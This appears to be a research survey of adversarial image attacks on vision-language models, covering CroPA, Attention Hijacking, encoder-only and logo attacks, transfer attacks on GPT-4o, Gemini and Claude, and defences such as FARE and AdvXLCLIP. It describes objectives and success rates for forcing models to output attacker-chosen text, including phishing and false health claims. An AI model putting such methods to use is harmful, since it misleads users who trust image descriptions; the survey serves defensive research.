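Someone who posts a perturbed photograph online usually can't know what other people will ask a model about it. In *An Image is Worth 1000 Lies*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) looked for a single perturbed image that produces the same false reply to many prompts. They tested VLMs that can answer questions, classify images or write captions, depending on the prompt.

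The obvious method is to compute the perturbation on several prompts at once. This helps, but beyond about ten prompts further ones add little. Luo and colleagues therefore developed CroPA (Cross-Prompt Attack), which also perturbs the prompts. It adds a learned change to the prompt's word vectors:

min over δᵥ, max over δₜ: loss(image + δᵥ, prompt + δₜ, target text)

CroPA optimizes an image perturbation δᵥ to lower the loss on the target text and a prompt perturbation δₜ to raise it. The image must therefore elicit the target even when prompts are altered to prevent it. At each step, CroPA picks one of its ten prompts at random and updates the image perturbation. It updates the prompt perturbation less often, because equally frequent updates made the search sensitive to step size. When the search ends, the attacker discards the prompt perturbations and keeps only the perturbed image.

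Luo and colleagues found that each altered vector was still closest to its original word. In a plot of the prompts, however, the altered versions hardly overlapped with the originals. So CroPA trains the image on prompts that no one could type, which may explain why adding more ordinary prompts doesn't have the same effect.

The main tests used OpenFlamingo-9B, an open vision-language model, with COCO photographs and a perturbation budget of 16/255. An attack counted as successful only if the reply matched the target text exactly.

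| Method and target | General questions | Questions about the particular image | Classification | Captioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, "unknown" | 24% | 39% | 21% | 5% |
| Ten prompts, "unknown" | 67% | 86% | 64% | 31% |
| CroPA, "unknown" | 92% | 98% | 70% | 34% |
| CroPA, "not sure" | 88% | 86% | 30% | 17% |
| CroPA, "very good" | 95% | 97% | 64% | 27% |
| CroPA, "I am sorry" | 90% | 96% | 75% | 72% |
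| CroPA, "metaphor" | 96% | 99% | 92% | 62% |

For the target "unknown", perturbing the prompts helped most with general questions and made little difference to captioning. Luo and colleagues found no link between a target's success and its length, meaning or frequency.

OpenFlamingo answered "metaphor" 99% of the time when asked about the particular image, although the word makes no sense as an answer to almost any question about a photograph. The language prior that protected MCB and N2NMN from such answers did not protect this VLM. A looser limit on the perturbation can't explain the difference, since a budget of 16/255 keeps the root-mean-square change to 16 or less. The more likely reason is that MCB and N2NMN choose from a fixed list of answers learned with particular questions, while a language model can write any text. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

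CroPA's perturbations worked across prompts but rarely transferred between models. Targeted success was near zero on models with a very different architecture and about 10% between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, two related VLMs. Luo and colleagues propose that people could perturb their own photographs so that VLMs answer "unknown" to questions about private details. The poor transfer limits this use, because the perturbation would protect a photograph only from the model used to compute it, or at best from a closely related one.

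### What a reproduction found

Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting CroPA*, repeated the experiments with the original code and confirmed the main result. On OpenFlamingo with the target "unknown", CroPA succeeded on 97% of general questions and 99% of questions about the particular image. It again had a higher overall success rate than both simpler methods on all six target texts.

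Success was lowest on captioning. With the target "not sure", it was 0.1%, compared with 17% in the original study. Mittal and colleagues suggest that abstract targets with little visual meaning are harder to reach. But the target "metaphor", which is also abstract, had a 58% success rate on captioning in their test.

The reproduction differed more from the original study when the prompt included two example images, which OpenFlamingo users can add to show the model a task. Luo and colleagues had reported that captioning success with the target "unknown" fell from 34% to 26% when these examples were added. In the reproduction it fell from 42% to 3%, although success on questions stayed above 94%. More optimisation steps raised the overall success rate, as in the original study, but success on individual tasks went up and down.

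Mittal and colleagues also tested whether the perturbations worked on other models, counting any wrong output as a success. Even by this easier standard, perturbations computed on BLIP-2 succeeded only 14% of the time on OpenFlamingo, and those computed on OpenFlamingo succeeded 3% of the time on BLIP-2. Between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, the rate was 51% in one direction and 23% in the other. A single perturbation for all images had an untargeted success rate of 44%. The attack took over six hours on one graphics card for 50 images.

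They then tried starting CroPA from something better than random noise. They used an image generator to make a picture of the target text, then perturbed the photograph until the encoder's output for it resembled the output for that picture. On BLIP-2 with the target "bomb", starting CroPA from this perturbation raised captioning success from 70% to 94%. The comparisons for "unknown" and "I am sorry" are less reliable because the published figures for ordinary CroPA on BLIP-2 match those for OpenFlamingo to four decimal places and probably come from the wrong model.

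### Keeping attention on the image

CroPA makes the perturbation work against difficult prompts, but it doesn't explain why some perturbations still work when the question changes. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in the language model's attention, which determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next word of the reply.

They first ran an ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) attack on InternVL-2.5, an open VLM. As the attack progressed, some attention heads (parallel units that each compute their own attention weights) in the middle layers shifted weight from the words of the question to the image. This pattern persisted when the attack also worked on a new question and broke down when it didn't.

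Such a correlation could have arisen without attention being the cause, so Wang and colleagues built the pattern into the attack. For each selected head and each token of the target reply, they add a penalty:

max(0, 1.5 − average attention to an image token / average attention to a question token)²

If image tokens get half as much attention on average as question tokens, the ratio is 0.5 and the penalty is 1. The penalty is zero at a ratio of 1.5 or more. This threshold is stricter than it may seem because the ratio compares averages per token. With 256 image tokens and 20 question tokens, a ratio of 1.5 means the image gets about 95% of the total attention to image and question tokens.

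The attack applies this penalty to 40% of the heads in every layer. It also uses two rephrased versions of the question during optimisation. It reduces the step size over time because the loss otherwise tends to oscillate in later steps.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on 100 photographs with five target replies, from "None." to a 17-word refusal. The budget was again 16/255, and an attempt succeeded only if the reply matched the target character for character. They compared the attack with PGD and two others. Each cell in the table gives the success rate for PGD, then the rate for Attention Hijacking.

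| Model | Same question | Rephrased question | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69% / 98% | 52% / 86% | 24% / 67% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 93% / 98% | 34% / 97% | 4% / 96% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 27% / 88% | 12% / 79% | 2% / 66% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 96% / 98% | 83% / 89% | 30% / 65% |

PGD did not use the rephrased questions in this comparison. In a separate test on InternVL-2.5 with one target reply, adding them raised PGD's success on unrelated questions from 1% to 12%, while Attention Hijacking reached 99.6%. When Wang and colleagues removed only the attention penalty, Attention Hijacking's success fell to 14% on unrelated questions but stayed at 91% on rephrased ones. The penalty therefore matters most when the new question has little in common with the original.

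Wang and colleagues also tried a loss that pushed all attention onto the image tokens and spread it evenly among them. It succeeded on only 20% of unrelated questions, so more attention to the image isn't enough by itself. A penalty that stops at a threshold may leave the search more freedom to produce the target text.

With a smaller perturbation budget of 4/255, the attack on InternVL-2.5 still succeeded on 85% of rephrased questions and 74% of unrelated ones. After JPEG compression, rotation, cropping or added noise, the full-budget attack succeeded on 62% to 74% of unrelated questions.

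In another test, the attack was designed to make the model answer "No, there is nothing in the image" to one yes-or-no question about the objects in each photograph. Wang and colleagues then asked five other yes-or-no questions about the objects in the same photograph. The model answered these incorrectly 96% of the time, compared with 40% after PGD and 22% without an attack. A language model judged the answers, so these rates are less certain than those based on exact matching.

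Wang and colleagues did not compare their method with CroPA, and the two studies used different models and questions, so their success rates don't show which attack is stronger. Both attacks need the model's weights. Perturbations computed on InternVL-2.5 worked poorly on the other three VLMs, whose image encoders and language models differ from InternVL-2.5's.

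## Attacking and hardening the image encoder that many models share

Attention Hijacking's perturbations worked poorly between models with different image encoders, but many VLMs share an encoder. For example, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use different language models and connect them to the image in different ways, but both get their image vectors from ViT-L/14, a version of CLIP, with its original weights.

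The reply of such a model to a picture x and a question q has the form

reply = L(C(E(x)), q)

where E is the encoder, C the connector and L the language model. The picture affects the reply only through E(x). Suppose an attacker alters the mug photograph until E produces exactly the vectors it produces for a photograph of a bus. Any connector and language model then receive the same input for both pictures. Every model with this encoder will caption the mug as a bus, so the attacker doesn't need to know which of these models people will use.

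In practice the vectors match only approximately, and the remaining difference may affect one language model more than another. The argument also requires the same resizing of the picture and identical encoder weights, which change if a developer trains the encoder E further.

### One step per colour value

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) attacked OpenFlamingo-9B with its original CLIP encoder. They used APGD, a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size automatically, and computed gradients through the whole model, not just the encoder. Their smaller perturbation budget was 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record.

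The untargeted attack ran for 500 steps on each of 1,000 samples per dataset:

| Test | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 84.0 | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 59.6 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| OK-VQA answers (accuracy) | 34.7% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| VizWiz answers (accuracy) | 17.9% | 3.1% | 2.1% |

To find out how low a CIDEr score can reasonably go, Schlarmann and Hein shuffled human captions among 1,000 COCO images. These mismatched captions averaged 3.0, which is higher than the model's captions scored under attack at 4/255. At 1/255, the model captioned a herd of horses in a field as a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket.

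The main concern was harm to honest users. A third party puts an altered picture online, and someone else asks a model to describe it. The reply directs that person to a fraudulent website or makes a false health claim. The user has little reason to be suspicious, because the picture looks normal and the model is usually reliable. This only works if the perturbation is small, unlike in a jailbreak, where the person who supplies the picture wants the model to misbehave and doesn't care whether the perturbation shows. The perturbation budgets were therefore tight.

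With the target "Please reset your password", the attack succeeded on 51.7% of images at 1/255 and on all of them at 4/255. With a longer target, a false claim about side effects after vaccination, it succeeded on 4.0% of images at 1/255 and 83.8% at 4/255. These figures probably understate the risk, because computing time limited the tests to 500 steps, and an attacker preparing a single picture can run more. On a smaller set of 100 images at 1/255, the targeted success rate rose from 56% after 500 steps to 83% after 5,000.

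### The same pictures on another model

Because these attacks also used gradients from the language model, they don't show how much of the damage passes through the encoder. A later experiment in *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives a better idea, using COCO images perturbed at 4/255 to attack one VLM and then given to another. Images made for OpenFlamingo reduced LLaVA-1.5's CIDEr score from 115.5 to 25.5. Images made for LLaVA reduced OpenFlamingo's from 79.7 to 8.3. Their language models, MPT and Vicuna, have little in common.

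They then replaced LLaVA's encoder with a hardened version and left the connector and language model unchanged. LLaVA scored 108.8 on the images made for OpenFlamingo, about the same as on clean images. The perturbations therefore depended on the original encoder's weights. But these attacks were untargeted, and making a second model write one exact sentence would require a closer match.

### Attacking only the encoder

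An attacker can compute the perturbation without using the language model. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, matched the altered picture's vectors to those of a chosen target picture, as Aafaq and colleagues had done with older captioning models. For an untargeted attack, they pushed the vectors away from those of the original picture.

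They drew 1,000 source pictures from ImageNet and paired each with a random target. For example, the target for a picture of a dog in a meadow might be a bedside lamp. After 50 steps, the VLM described the resulting image in one sentence. A small language model then judged whether that description matched the target or, for untargeted attacks, whether it differed from the original description.

| Model | Encoder's share of parameters | Targeted, budget 0.05 | Targeted, budget 0.20 | Untargeted, budget 0.05 |
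|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 14% | 41.2% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 1.6% | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18% | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

The budgets are much larger than in the OpenFlamingo tests. A budget of 0.05 is about 13/255, and 0.20 is 51/255, a fifth of the full range. Zini and colleagues call the perturbations imperceptible, which is doubtful for the largest budgets. The untargeted rates also lack a control, so they may include cases where random noise of the same size, or just a change of wording, would have led the judge to call two descriptions different.

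Phi-3.5-Vision's low targeted success rate may reflect a mismatched attack rather than a sturdy encoder. The attack had to be adapted by hand to each model's internal layers, so it may have matched the wrong vectors for this one, and the rate didn't rise when the budget quadrupled.

The method's main advantage is that it takes less time and memory. On Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder-only attack took about 100 seconds on one H100 graphics card, while an attack through the full model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. Across the two models measured, memory use fell from roughly 35–38 GB to 10–13 GB. The saving grows with the size of the language model, since the encoder makes up only 0.9% of the parameters in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Zini and colleagues expect perturbations to work on any system with the same encoder, but they tested each one only on the model it was computed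 for.

### A logo that contains the target

A perturbation can also be visible and still look harmless. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack*, placed familiar logos in pictures and optimised them to make CLIP choose a particular category. The target was "horse" for the Ferrari logo, which shows a horse, and "elephant" for the Evernote logo.

The method, LoSA, keeps the logo's outline and searches for the best colours, interior pattern, size and position. It needs CLIP's score for every category but no gradients. For up to 200 rounds, it moves 20 candidate designs, each described by 20 numbers, towards the best designs found so far. The search covers a pair of photographs, one in visible light and one in infrared, and succeeds only if CLIP picks the target category for both. On four datasets, it succeeded for 29% to 90% of the pairs.

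Part of this success comes from the logo's shape. When Zhang and colleagues removed the optimised interior pattern but still searched over colours and placement, joint success fell from 71% to 50%. Reporting a horse because the picture contains a horse emblem is a more understandable mistake than reporting one because of faint noise.

They next gave the altered pictures to six VLMs without further optimisation. A language model scored the captions out of 100 and marked the answers right or wrong. On the visible-light pictures, caption scores fell by 5 to 15 points and VQA accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points. Random patches also lowered caption scores, so some of that loss came from covering part of the scene. LLaVA-1.5's caption score fell by 14.2 points with the logos and 2.1 with random patches. For one version of BLIP-2 with the same CLIP encoder, the drops were 5.0 and 4.6. An attack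 evidently doesn't always transfer equally well between models that share an encoder, and the connector may account for some of the difference.

The models reported the target as an object in the scene in 30% of captions and 23% of answers to object-recognition questions. In infrared, the rates were 41% and 47%. The judge did not count mentions of a printed emblem, so these were errors about the scene. Classifier attacks in 2017, by contrast, seldom moved captions towards the false label. A logo adds visible evidence for its target, which probably makes its effect more likely to carry over from classification to language. All the logos were digital overlays, so the study did not show that a printed shirt would work in front of a camera.

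### Retraining the encoder without labels

If many models share a weakness because they use the same encoder, fixing that encoder might fix them all. Schlarmann and colleagues' method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), is a form of adversarial training, in which a model is trained on images that an attack has just altered to fool it.

FARE starts with a copy of CLIP's encoder and solves

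min over E_new of Σᵢ max over zᵢ: ‖E_new(zᵢ) − E_orig(xᵢ)‖₂², subject to ‖zᵢ − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here xᵢ is a clean training picture and zᵢ is an altered version within the budget. The inner maximisation searches for the zᵢ whose vector from the new encoder is farthest from the original encoder's vector for xᵢ. The outer minimisation then changes the new encoder's weights to reduce that distance.

In a simplified example, an encoder outputs two numbers. The original encoder gives the clean mug photograph the vector (3, 4), and ten steps of projected gradient descent find an altered version with the vector (−1, 1). The squared distance between the two vectors is 4² + 3² = 25. If the worst altered version the attack can find after training has the vector (2.7, 3.6), the loss has fallen from 25 to 0.25, and the connector receives almost what it would have received for the clean photograph.

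FARE needs no labels because it trains the encoder to copy the original encoder's output. Any collection of images would do. Schlarmann and colleagues used ImageNet without its labels so that they could compare FARE fairly with TeCoA, an earlier method that needs them. Two passes through ImageNet took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

TeCoA trains the encoder to match altered pictures with the right one of ImageNet's 1,000 class names. This creates two problems for captioning and VQA. First, the loss doesn't protect distinctions that the class names don't cover. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) likewise attributes TeCoA's weakness to overfitting and credits FARE with avoiding it by leaving out the text encoder. Second, TeCoA compares only the directions of vectors, so its loss is the same for (3, 4) and (30, 40), but LLaVA's connector would turn them into very different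 visual tokens.

FARE preserves both the direction and the length of image vectors. If its loss were zero, the new encoder would also give every clean training picture its original vector, since the clean picture is one of the permitted zᵢ. This is why a developer can put the new encoder into LLaVA or OpenFlamingo without retraining anything else. Keeping the vectors close to the originals also limits changes in how well pictures match text. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity between a picture and any text changes by at most twice the distance between the old and new image vectors, divided by the longer vector's length. If the vectors have length 10 and lie 0.5 apart, the similarity can change by no more than 0.1.

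They trained encoders at two budgets and tested them in LLaVA-1.5-7B, using 500 images per dataset for the attacks. Each cell gives the score on clean pictures, then at 2/255 and at 4/255:

| Encoder | COCO captions (CIDEr) | VQAv2 accuracy (%) | TextVQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 / 4.0 / 3.1 | 74.5 / 2.9 / 0.0 | 37.1 / 0.5 / 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 / 50.9 / 35.3 | 63.2 / 41.0 / 31.7 | 20.7 / 12.6 / 9.3 |
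| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 / 53.6 / 31.0 | 71.7 / 34.9 / 23.0 | 31.9 / 14.7 / 9.1 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 / 57.1 / 40.9 | 68.3 / 40.7 / 30.5 | 27.6 / 15.8 / 10.9 |

The hardened encoders keep the model's performance from collapsing, but attacks still reduce it substantially. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, an attack at the same perturbation budget lowers the COCO caption score by about 60%.

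FARE protected much better against attacks that force the model to output a chosen sentence. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six target texts, including stock-market advice and a phishing link, on 25 pictures each. With the original encoder, the attack succeeded in all 150 trials at each budget. It never succeeded against the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, and it succeeded three times with a 4/255 budget against the one trained at 2/255. This protection matters more for users than the lost CIDEr points, since a clumsy caption does less harm than a message chosen by an attacker.

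### Clean accuracy, stronger attacks and larger budgets

Hardening the encoder also reduces accuracy on images that haven't been attacked. When FARE is trained at 4/255, its score on unaltered images from TextVQA, which asks about writing in pictures, drops by about a quarter. LLaVA also becomes more likely to be wrong about which objects are present. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects, its mean F1 score (which accounts for both missed objects and false ones) falls from 84.5 to 76.3. With training at 2/255, it falls only to 80.8.

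Defences often look robust because they were tested with weak attacks. FARE was tested against an attacker who has the hardened weights and computes gradients through them, so the defence doesn't rely on secrecy. But its measured robustness still depends heavily on the attack. When Schlarmann and colleagues ran the 2023 attack against OpenFlamingo with a FARE encoder, the CIDEr score at 2/255 was 67.9. Their newer attack reduced it to 30.4 and took 40 minutes instead of five hours. It tries several reference captions per picture with fast, low-precision arithmetic, then runs the slower computation only on pictures that still get good captions. Any reported score under attack is therefore an upper limit, which a better attack may lower.

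Hardened encoders become much less accurate as the attack budget grows. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports classification results for a FARE encoder trained at 2/255. Its accuracy was 70.6% on clean pictures, 44.6% under attack at 2/255 and 18.6% at 4/255. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with targeted attacks meant to produce false captions. Their FARE encoder, trained at 4/255, partly resisted these attacks at that budget, but most succeeded at 8/255.

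### Stronger encoders

One way to improve on FARE is to add captions to its training. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps FARE's distance term and adds a second term. The new term moves the altered picture's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from that of the most similar caption of another picture. For the mug photograph, the competing caption might mention a red cup beside a bottle.

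The gains were small. At 4/255, the average CIDEr score on two captioning datasets rose from 30.6 with FARE to 32.7, and average VQA accuracy rose from 23.6% to 24.5%. Clean scores fell slightly. At 2/255, the caption term alone reached a CIDEr score of 30.1, compared with 39.2 for FARE's term alone. Most of the robustness therefore comes from FARE's term, which keeps the encoder close to the original.

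Malik and colleagues argue that this closeness also limits how robust the encoder can become. They used AdvXLCLIP encoders, which other researchers had trained from the start on attacked pictures, using image and text pairs collected from the web. Such an encoder doesn't reproduce CLIP's vectors, so LLaVA's connector and language model have to be trained to work with it.

The next table gives their results on 500 images per dataset. The last two columns of attacked scores come from an ensemble attack like the one that lowered FARE's earlier results.

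| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | COCO, 8/255, ensemble | OK-VQA, clean | OK-VQA, 8/255, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.3 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 56.3% | 0% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 108.7 | 67.2 | 48.6 | 17.9 | 52.4% | 8.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 102.3 | 81.0 | 53.1 | 53.8% | 26.6% |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 122.7 | 109.7 | 87.8 | 57.2 | 54.9% | 26.9% |

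AdvXLCLIP-L is the fairer comparison because it has the same architecture as the CLIP encoder it replaces, while H is larger. It almost eliminates the loss of clean accuracy on COCO and triples FARE's score under the strongest attack, though that attack still cuts its caption score by more than half. It also suppressed the targeted attacks at 8/255.

AdvXLCLIP's advantage probably comes from its large training set of pictures with text, which required far more computation than FARE's two passes through ImageNet. Not having to match CLIP's vectors can't be the whole reason for the improvement. An encoder hardened only on ImageNet classification didn't have to match them either, yet its average caption score under the ensemble attack was 7.3, below FARE's 13.0, though its smaller size may explain some of that gap.

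Training the rest of the VLM on attacked images helps only if the encoder is already robust. With the original CLIP encoder, this training cut LLaVA's average clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8 and left its score under the ensemble attack at zero. With AdvXLCLIP-L, the training raised average VQA accuracy under that attack from 25.9% to 30.2%, but lowered clean accuracy from 51.9% to 49.4%. Updating the encoder during this stage made captions less robust, so Malik and colleagues kept it fixed.

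### Cleaning the picture before the model receives it

Retraining the encoder takes access and money. A cheaper approach is to disrupt the perturbation before the image reaches the encoder. JPEG compression discards fine detail, blurring averages neighbouring pixels, and random cropping shifts the pattern relative to the encoder's grid of patches. Diffusion cleaning adds noise and then uses an image generator to remove it, which may also remove the perturbation.

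Compression, rotation, cropping and noise weakened Attention Hijacking, but the attack still succeeded on most unrelated questions. These transformations are a poor defence even against an attacker who has not adapted to them.

An attacker who knows the cleaning step can include it in the optimisation. Blur is a weighted average, so gradients pass through it. The rounding in JPEG compression blocks them, but the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For random crops or noise, the attacker averages the loss over many random draws to look for a perturbation that works on most of them. Diffusion makes the gradient slower to calculate and takes more computation, which hinders the attack but doesn't guarantee protection.

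Malik and colleagues tested random noise against an attacker who averages in this way. Noise still raised the undefended LLaVA's scores from near zero to levels comparable to those of robust models, and it barely affected clean pictures. It seems to work because small changes easily disturb the attack's effect on a picture's features. Noise raised the cosine similarity between the features of the altered and clean versions of a picture from 0.53 to 0.71. With their hardened model, the similarity was already about 0.95, so noise could correct little.

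They also report that the protection does not hold against fully adaptive white-box attackers, and they recommend noise only where the attacker lacks full knowledge of the system. Diffusion has even less support as a defense against false captions, because the earlier VLM work they cite used it on jailbreak images. Without a hardened encoder, warning the model in its prompt that the image may have been altered helped only marginally.

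Visible logos don't rely on fine detail that compression or noise would destroy. Zhang and colleagues tried three methods for removing them and measured how often CLIP still chose the target in both photographs. The rate fell from 64% to between 22% and 57%, depending on the method. The most effective method used the logo's shape and size, which a real defender would first have to discover. The logos had also not been optimised to resist removal.

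## Attacks that carry over to commercial models

The companies behind GPT, Gemini and Claude don't disclose their models' weights, which image encoders they use, or whether they have hardened those encoders. An attacker could roughly estimate the gradients through repeated queries, but these cost money and may attract attention. Most attacks on commercial models therefore use perturbations crafted on open encoders and rely on them to transfer.

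### Matching vectors on open encoders

The attacker starts with a target, which can be a text such as "a bus on a city street" or a picture of one. In general terms, the attack solves

max over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: (1/S) Σᵢ cos(Eᵢ(x + δ), rᵢ)

Here x is the original photograph, S is the number of surrogate encoders, Eᵢ is one of those encoders, and rᵢ is that encoder's vector for the target. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. An untargeted attack instead moves the picture's vector away from the vector of the original photograph or its caption.

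This formula doesn't include the closed model, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the attack will work on that model. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounding-Driven Attack* that the perturbation must also alter the vectors in the closed model's encoder, and the altered vectors must then change what the language model writes.

The attack on the open model LLaVA succeeded less often when the surrogate encoder differed from LLaVA's own. With the CLIP encoder that LLaVA uses, the attack produced a wrong caption for 55.4% of pictures. The rate fell to 36.6% with a smaller CLIP encoder, 34.2% with SigLIP, which was also trained on pictures and text, and 19.6% with DINOv2, which was trained on pictures alone.

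Models also differ in which parts of a picture they rely on. Zhang and colleagues compared the 20% of image patches that mattered most to LLaVA with the 20% that mattered most to its CLIP encoder. The overlap (patches in both sets divided by patches in either) was 0.112, and two random selections of that size would give about 0.111. An attack that concentrates on the patches that matter most to its surrogate model may therefore make many of its changes in areas the target model hardly uses.

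Using several surrogates reduces this problem. Suppose one pixel pattern raises the similarity to "bus" by 0.20 on the first encoder and not at all on the second, while another raises it by 0.12 on both. An attacker who optimizes against the first encoder alone would choose the first pattern, but one who optimizes the average would choose the second, because its average increase is 0.12 rather than 0.10. A pattern that works on two encoders is more likely to work on a third than a pattern that works on only one.

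When a commercial service resizes or crops a picture, it can disrupt a perturbation computed only on the whole picture. Matching enlarged crops to the target as well helps the attack carry over, because many parts of the picture then have to resemble the target at several sizes.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that such measures matter a lot. In what appears to be their ordinary single-surrogate set-up, attacks on GPT-4o and Gemini succeeded at most about 20% of the time, even with a budget of 16/255. With three CLIP surrogates and randomly varied inputs, the success rate reached 80.0% on GPT-4o and 66.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash with a smaller budget of 8/255. They made both changes together, so these figures don't show which contributed more.

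### The first tests, in 2023

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of attack, with GPT-4 as an example of a closed target. Its method, AttackVLM, computes perturbations on open encoders such as CLIP and tries them on larger models such as MiniGPT-4, which is also open. One version alters the photograph to match the target text. Another generates an image from the target text, then alters the photograph to match that image.

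Matching a drawing of the target usually works better than matching its text. In *SGHA-Attack*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) reran both methods on 1,000 pairs of pictures and target texts with a budget of 8/255. Matching a drawing made LLaVA describe the target in 61.0% of cases, compared with 27.6% for matching the text. On LLaVA-NeXT, a much larger model, the rates were 15.6% and 4.1%. A drawing probably guides the attack better because it shows what the target might look like, which a short text mostly leaves open.

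Also in 2023, Dong, Chen and colleagues tested Google's chatbot Bard. They edited each picture to move its vector away from its original position in several surrogate models, without aiming for a particular reply. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), the attack succeeded on 22% of image descriptions.

That figure is now mainly of historical interest. When Zhang and colleagues ran the Bard attack with three surrogates and varied inputs, it succeeded on 45.7% of pictures for GPT-4o, 36.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 53.3% for GPT-5.4. These rates don't show that later models are easier to fool than Bard was, since the pictures, settings and test of success may all have differed.

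### Targeted captions on GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude

M-Attack applied local-crop matching to commercial models. During the search, it randomly crops and resizes the picture and matches these local views to the target. Its paper, *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), claims in its subtitle a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

SGHA-Attack builds on this approach by generating several pictures of the target, because a single picture of a bus shows one colour, one angle and one street, and the search may overfit to those details. Wang and colleagues give more weight to the pictures that best match the target text. They match the surrogate's intermediate layers as well as its final output, to make the perturbation depend less on one encoder's last steps.

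They used 100 pairs of pictures and target texts to compare the three attacks on commercial models, and GPT-4 judged the replies. Each cell gives the share of pictures on which the attack misled the model in any way, then the share on which the reply matched the target.

| Attack | Budget | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, matching a drawing | 8/255 | 8% / 0% | 7% / 0% | 12% / 0% |
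| M-Attack | 8/255 | 32% / 4% | 25% / 3% | 19% / 1% |
| SGHA-Attack | 8/255 | 61% / 20% | 37% / 8% | 25% / 3% |
| AttackVLM, matching a drawing | 16/255 | 14% / 0% | 9% / 0% | 19% / 0% |
| M-Attack | 16/255 | 87% / 47% | 79% / 45% | 52% / 7% |
| SGHA-Attack | 16/255 | 97% / 79% | 89% / 67% | 67% / 26% |

The 2023 method never produced the target on these models, although it often did on open ones. SGHA-Attack produced it for most pictures on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, but only at the larger budget. The attacks at 16/255 also ran for three times as many steps, so the larger budget may not explain the whole difference. With 100 pictures, small differences mean little. On Claude 3.5 at 8/255, SGHA-Attack's 3% and M-Attack's 1% differ by two pictures.

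In one example, GPT-4o described a picture of a monkey as a baseball player about to pitch. In another, Gemini 2.0 described a person launching a kite where the original image showed a box.

SGHA-Attack worked much better on open models. At 8/255, it produced the target on 96.4% of pictures for LLaVA, compared with 20% for GPT-4o. With LLaVA, an attacker can choose a surrogate that closely matches the model's public CLIP encoder.

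### Where to spend the perturbation

A budget of 16/255 limits every pixel equally, but some parts of a picture matter more to the caption than others. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (GDA) locates the patches that a short description of the picture refers to. For the mug photograph, these would be the patches showing the mug and the carton. Zhang and colleagues found that masking such patches removed more of the captions' original keywords than masking the same number of patches at random.

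GDA then allows larger changes in the relevant patches and smaller ones elsewhere. Its stated budget of 8/255 is an average over the picture, not a limit on each pixel. By default, GDA spreads a fifth of the total evenly and distributes the rest according to relevance. If a quarter of the picture is equally relevant and the rest is irrelevant, a relevant pixel can change by up to 27.2/255 and an irrelevant one by only 1.6/255.

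This makes GDA's results hard to compare with attacks that keep every pixel within 8/255. Removing the uneven allocation reduced success from 55.4% to 48.8% on LLaVA and from 39.0% to 31.2% on Qwen2.5-VL. The rates on commercial models would probably also be somewhat lower under a strict limit.

On GPT-5.4, GDA's untargeted captioning attack succeeded on 81.7% of pictures, about the same as on GPT-4o. Across the three commercial models, it beat the best of three older attacks by 8 to 18 percentage points. All four attacks used the same surrogate models, with varied inputs.

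The results for VQA are less clear. On questions about text in images, GPT-4o gave wrong answers 19.4% of the time without an attack and 43.0% after GDA. But seven other attacks, including some that did poorly on captions, raised its error rate to between 37.6% and 41.4%. Any noise as large as these perturbations may make small lettering harder to read. A comparison with random noise would show how much of the increase comes from the computed pattern.

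Zhang and colleagues also gave 100 attacked chest X-rays to GPT-4.1 and asked it to choose among four diagnoses. They counted 61% as successful attacks. In one case, the diagnosis changed from lung opacity to COVID-19, and the model described signs of COVID-19 in detail. They don't report GPT-4.1's error rate on the same X-rays without the attack, so the 61% may include mistakes it would have made anyway.

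Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to targeted captions in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*. Their attack, SAGA, uses an open VLM's attention to find sensitive parts of the picture, changes those first, and gradually moves to others. They reason that once an attack draws attention away from one region, the remaining regions gain attention roughly in proportion to what they had before. The predicted and measured changes correlated only moderately (r = 0.41).

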